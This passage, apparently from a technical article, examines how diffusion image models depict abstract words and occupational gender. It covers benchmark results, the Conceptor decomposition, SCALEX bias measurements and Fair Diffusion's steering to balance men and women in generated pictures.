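A second test uses 30 pairs of related words, such as "belief" and "faith". Another AI model sees an image made for one of the two words and has to choose which word, so random guessing would be right half the time. The benchmark also measures how varied a model's images are by comparing the images themselves and short descriptions of the visual metaphor in each. The table counts the words for which both a model's three images and their descriptions were less varied than usual.

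| Model | Images that pass | Words with little variety (of 150) | Correct choices between related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 112 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 49 | 83.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 65 | 76.1% |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 19 | 83.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 26 | 90.6% |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 37 | 72.8% |

GPT-Image-2 expressed most words well, but it did so by repeating the same imagery, such as a bird in flight for "freedom" and wedding rings and hearts for "marriage". For 31.3% of the words, NextStep-1.1 varied the style and composition but used much the same metaphor.

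Words about communication between people scored lowest, averaging 0.36, compared with 0.64 for words about space, time and quantity. "Dream" scored 0.98 and "colour" 0.97, while "disagreement" scored 0.11 and "excuse" 0.17. Wang and colleagues explain that an excuse depends on what someone says and intends, which a still image can't easily show. People's ratings of how easy a word is to picture predicted the scores only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22.

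These results provide a baseline for interpreting steering, although they come from prompting and so can't show what steering itself does. If a model has a stock picture for an abstract word, steering towards the word will probably bring in parts of that picture. If steering a street scene towards "freedom" then adds a bird, that would show that the model has learned a common symbol of freedom, but not that it has learned a general idea of it. Anyone steering towards an abstract concept should first generate a few dozen images from the word alone and note what recurs in them.

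Only 12.7% of Qwen-Image's images passed, yet the judge could tell related words apart from its images better than from any other model's. This suggests that an image can contain enough clues to identify a word without expressing what the word means. The same may be true of the old car, which raters might correctly match to "carbon emissions" because of a learned visual association.

*ACVA-Bench* tests whether a judge can tell apart images for related words. The judge always distinguished "marriage" from "family", but got only 47% right for "oath" and "promise", no better than guessing. This test would be easy to adapt to steering. A researcher could steer images of the same car away from "safety" and away from "comfort", then check whether a judge who doesn't know the phrases can tell the two sets apart.

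The scores are approximate. On 90 images that people also rated, the AI judge's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.62 between one person's ratings and another's. The judge also belongs to the same family as two of the tested models and might favor them, although they came only third and fifth. Some current image systems include a language model, which may choose the bird before the image generator starts drawing, so a high pass rate for such a system doesn't show that its image generator has learned the meaning of the word.

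### Rebuilding a concept from other words

Instead of steering towards an abstract word and interpreting the picture, a researcher can look for the words that would produce the same pictures. This is the purpose of Conceptor, a method introduced in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023). It replaces the vector for a word with a weighted sum of the vectors for other words:

$$w^*=\sum_i \alpha_i\,w_i$$

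Training adjusts the weights $\alpha_i$ until $w^*$ makes Stable Diffusion produce pictures like those for the original word, with a penalty that encourages a short list of words. The words with the largest weights describe what the model draws for the concept. Researchers can also steer the picture by changing one weight, which shows what that word contributes.

For "carbon emissions", large weights on "vintage" and "smoke" would support the explanation based on learned associations, and nobody would have to guess these words in advance. The method wouldn't show where the association comes from, because the sum enters the model through the text encoder. The list also may not be unique, since different combinations of words might produce similar pictures.

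A single word can also stand for several visual features. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* applied the method to 188 concepts, and one of the words it found in "professor" was "nerdy". Changing the weight of "nerdy" affected baldness, glasses, the suit and the background at once. The word labels a stereotype of how a professor looks, which the model has learned whether or not it has also learned what professors do.

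### What a gender direction carries with it

Learned associations are a problem for someone who wants to prove understanding, but they are exactly what someone who studies bias is looking for. *SCALEX* measures them in the U-Net's bottleneck. It uses an add-on that makes Stable Diffusion predict the finished image in a single step, and records the bottleneck activations for many prompts. Let $h_0$ be the activations for a neutral prompt about a doctor, and $h_f$ and $h_m$ those for the same prompt with "female" or "male" added. The model's lean is

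$$\Delta=d(h_f,h_0)-d(h_m,h_0)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, or one minus the cosine similarity. A positive value means that the neutral doctor is closer to the male one. The table compares this lean with the share of women in images from neutral prompts for six of the ten professions tested.

| Profession | Lean towards male, SD 1.5 | Women in images, SD 1.5 | Lean towards male, SDXL | Women in images, SDXL |
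|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.0107 | 60% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 42% | 0.0172 | 33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% | 0.0185 | 3% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% | 0.0371 | 23% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% | 0.0428 | 7% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% | 0.0917 | 0% |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rank correlation between the ten professions' lean and the share of men in their images is about 0.83. The lean doesn't predict this share precisely. For example, chefs have a smaller lean than doctors, but far fewer of the chefs in the images are women. Four of the hundred prompts meant to be neutral contain "his" or "her", such as a lawyer "at his desk", which slightly affects the results for lawyers, teachers and scientists. CLIP assigned the genders, and its labels matched manual ones for 96% of 1,800 images.

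The choice of words for a gender direction also affects the results. *SCALEX* repeated the test with "man" and "woman", with pronouns, with first names such as John and Sarah, and with titles. On SDXL, the results with "man" and "woman" or with pronouns correlated with the original ones at 0.96 or higher, but those with first names correlated at only 0.62. First names also suggest an age and a region, so a direction computed as "Sarah" minus "John" changes more than gender.

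To find out which features are associated with gender, *SCALEX* compared the activations for descriptions of a person's hair that don't mention gender with those for "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". The activations for a bald head with a beard were closer to those for the man by 0.20, and the activations for shoulder-length hair with soft curls were closer to those for the woman by 0.21.

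These numbers have a direct consequence for steering. Suppose we scale all the activation vectors to length 1, and write $h_w$ for the woman, $h_m$ for the man and $h_c$ for the curls. Then

$$(h_w-h_m)\cdot h_c=d(h_m,h_c)-d(h_w,h_c)\approx 0.21$$

Adding the difference between "woman" and "man" therefore also moves the activations towards long, curly hair. For the bald head with a beard, the same product is about −0.20, so the activations move away from it. Whether the finished picture changes in the same way depends on the later layers. *SCALEX* shows a direction of this kind turning a king, a farmer and a scientist into women, but it doesn't measure what else changed in the pictures.

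Similar effects are likely in semantic guidance. *SEGA* warns that edits of a person's gender will "inevitably inherit" the model's stereotypes, because they use what the model has learned. The same problem has been measured in the bottleneck, where the "glasses" direction of Haas and colleagues changed age and gender more than it changed glasses.

Researchers can reduce this problem by mentioning the unwanted feature on both sides of the comparison. The difference between "a woman with short hair" and "a man with short hair" should contain less hair length, because the shared part cancels. This works only for features that the researcher has thought of. *SCALEX* also offers a way to find others, by grouping the activations for thousands of captions and looking at what each group has in common. In a set of food captions, one group contained only dishes on square plates and another contained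 only dishes on rectangular plates. Few people would have thought to test for plate shape.

### Balancing the people in pictures of occupations

Semantic guidance can also counteract an association. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, used it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to balance the number of men and women in pictures of 150 occupations. For comparison, they collected 1.83 million pictures of these occupations from LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images. A classifier labelled the apparent gender of people in both the generated and the LAION-5B pictures. They treated an occupation as balanced if between 46% and 54% of the people looked female.

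If the model only reproduced how often things appear together in training, its pictures would have about the same proportions as the dataset. The proportions matched to within four percentage points for only 22% of the occupations. The pictures were further from balance than the training data for 56% of occupations, and closer for the remaining 22%. Teachers, for example, were almost evenly split in the dataset but not in the generated pictures. Classifier-free guidance may explain some of the exaggeration, since it favours typical images over unusual ones, but Friedrich and colleagues didn't test this. Their estimates for the dataset are also uncertain, because they searched it with CLIP, which has its own biases.

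They showed these biases by measuring how similar different groups of images are in CLIP. Pictures of men were closer to science and engineering, and pictures of women to the arts and care work, with effect sizes of about 0.6. When they compared white men with Black women, the effect sizes rose to between 1.0 and 1.6. They concluded that skin colour amplifies the gender bias, but this comparison changes gender and skin colour at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

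To balance the pictures, the method flips a coin for each one:

1. On heads, steer towards "female person" and away from "male person".
2. On tails, do the opposite.
3. Leave the prompt, the seed and the other settings as they were.

It does this regardless of how the person would have looked without steering. Let $a$ be the share of women after a push towards "female person", and $c$ the share after a push towards "male person". The overall share of women is then

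$$\frac{a+c}{2}$$

If both pushes always work, $a=1$ and $c=0$, and 50% of the pictures show women however unbalanced the occupation was. Suppose instead that only 5% of a model's firefighters are women, that the push towards "female person" changes 80% of the men to women, and that the opposite push leaves 1% women. Then $a=0.05+0.95\times0.8=0.81$ and $c=0.01$, so the overall share of women is their average, 41%, which is outside the target range. Choosing the push by coin flip therefore balances the pictures only if the push succeeds almost every time, even against a strong association.

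After steering, the median share of women was within the target range both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female, although some individual occupations still missed it. The clearest failure was "dishwasher", because many of the pictures showed the machine. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the limited terms the model has learned.

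A user who wants a different proportion can use a biased coin, for example to match a country's employment statistics. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the same control could make the pictures more stereotyped.

### What a balanced count leaves out

Friedrich and colleagues report that steering makes "only minor changes" to the rest of the picture, but their evidence is a set of example pictures. The counts measure only apparent gender, so they would be the same even if every woman had long hair and make-up and looked 25, or if the female firefighters had lost their helmets.

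The measurements in *SCALEX* suggest that changes of this kind are likely. The push uses the model's own directions for "female person" and "male person", which include whatever the model associates with each. Steering can therefore correct how often women appear in images of an occupation while adding to the stereotypes about how they look. In an advertisement for firefighters, those stereotypes might matter as much as how often women appear.

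A fuller test would therefore rate age, hair, clothing, facial expression and the tools of the job, as well as gender. The method can produce a female and a male version of the same picture from each seed, so the researcher can compare them in pairs. If the male version holds a stethoscope in 80% of the pairs and the female version in 50% (again, invented numbers), the gender direction affects how much the person looks like a doctor. To separate the model's ordinary stereotypes from the effect of steering, the researcher can add a third set of images made by prompting for "a female doctor". If the women in that set also hold stethoscopes less often, the model already had the association and steering did not create it.

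If the test finds such a side effect, the user can add another edit prompt or choose a pair of prompts that keeps the feature constant, then repeat the measurements. Removing one association may strengthen another. For example, when Haas and colleagues removed age from their "glasses" direction, its effect on hats grew.

The test should also cover the settings people will use. Since stronger guidance reduces variety, a balance measured at one guidance scale may not hold at another. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) evaluates three models, including a version of FLUX.2, at five guidance scales each. It uses several prompt wordings, such as a portrait, a smiling person and a person at work, and classifies the people in the images by apparent ethnicity as well as gender.

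Even a method that passes all these tests changes only the pictures made with it. Friedrich and colleagues steer against biases that someone has already identified, for example with a table of prompts that need steering. If a prompt isn't in the table, the model's associations return.
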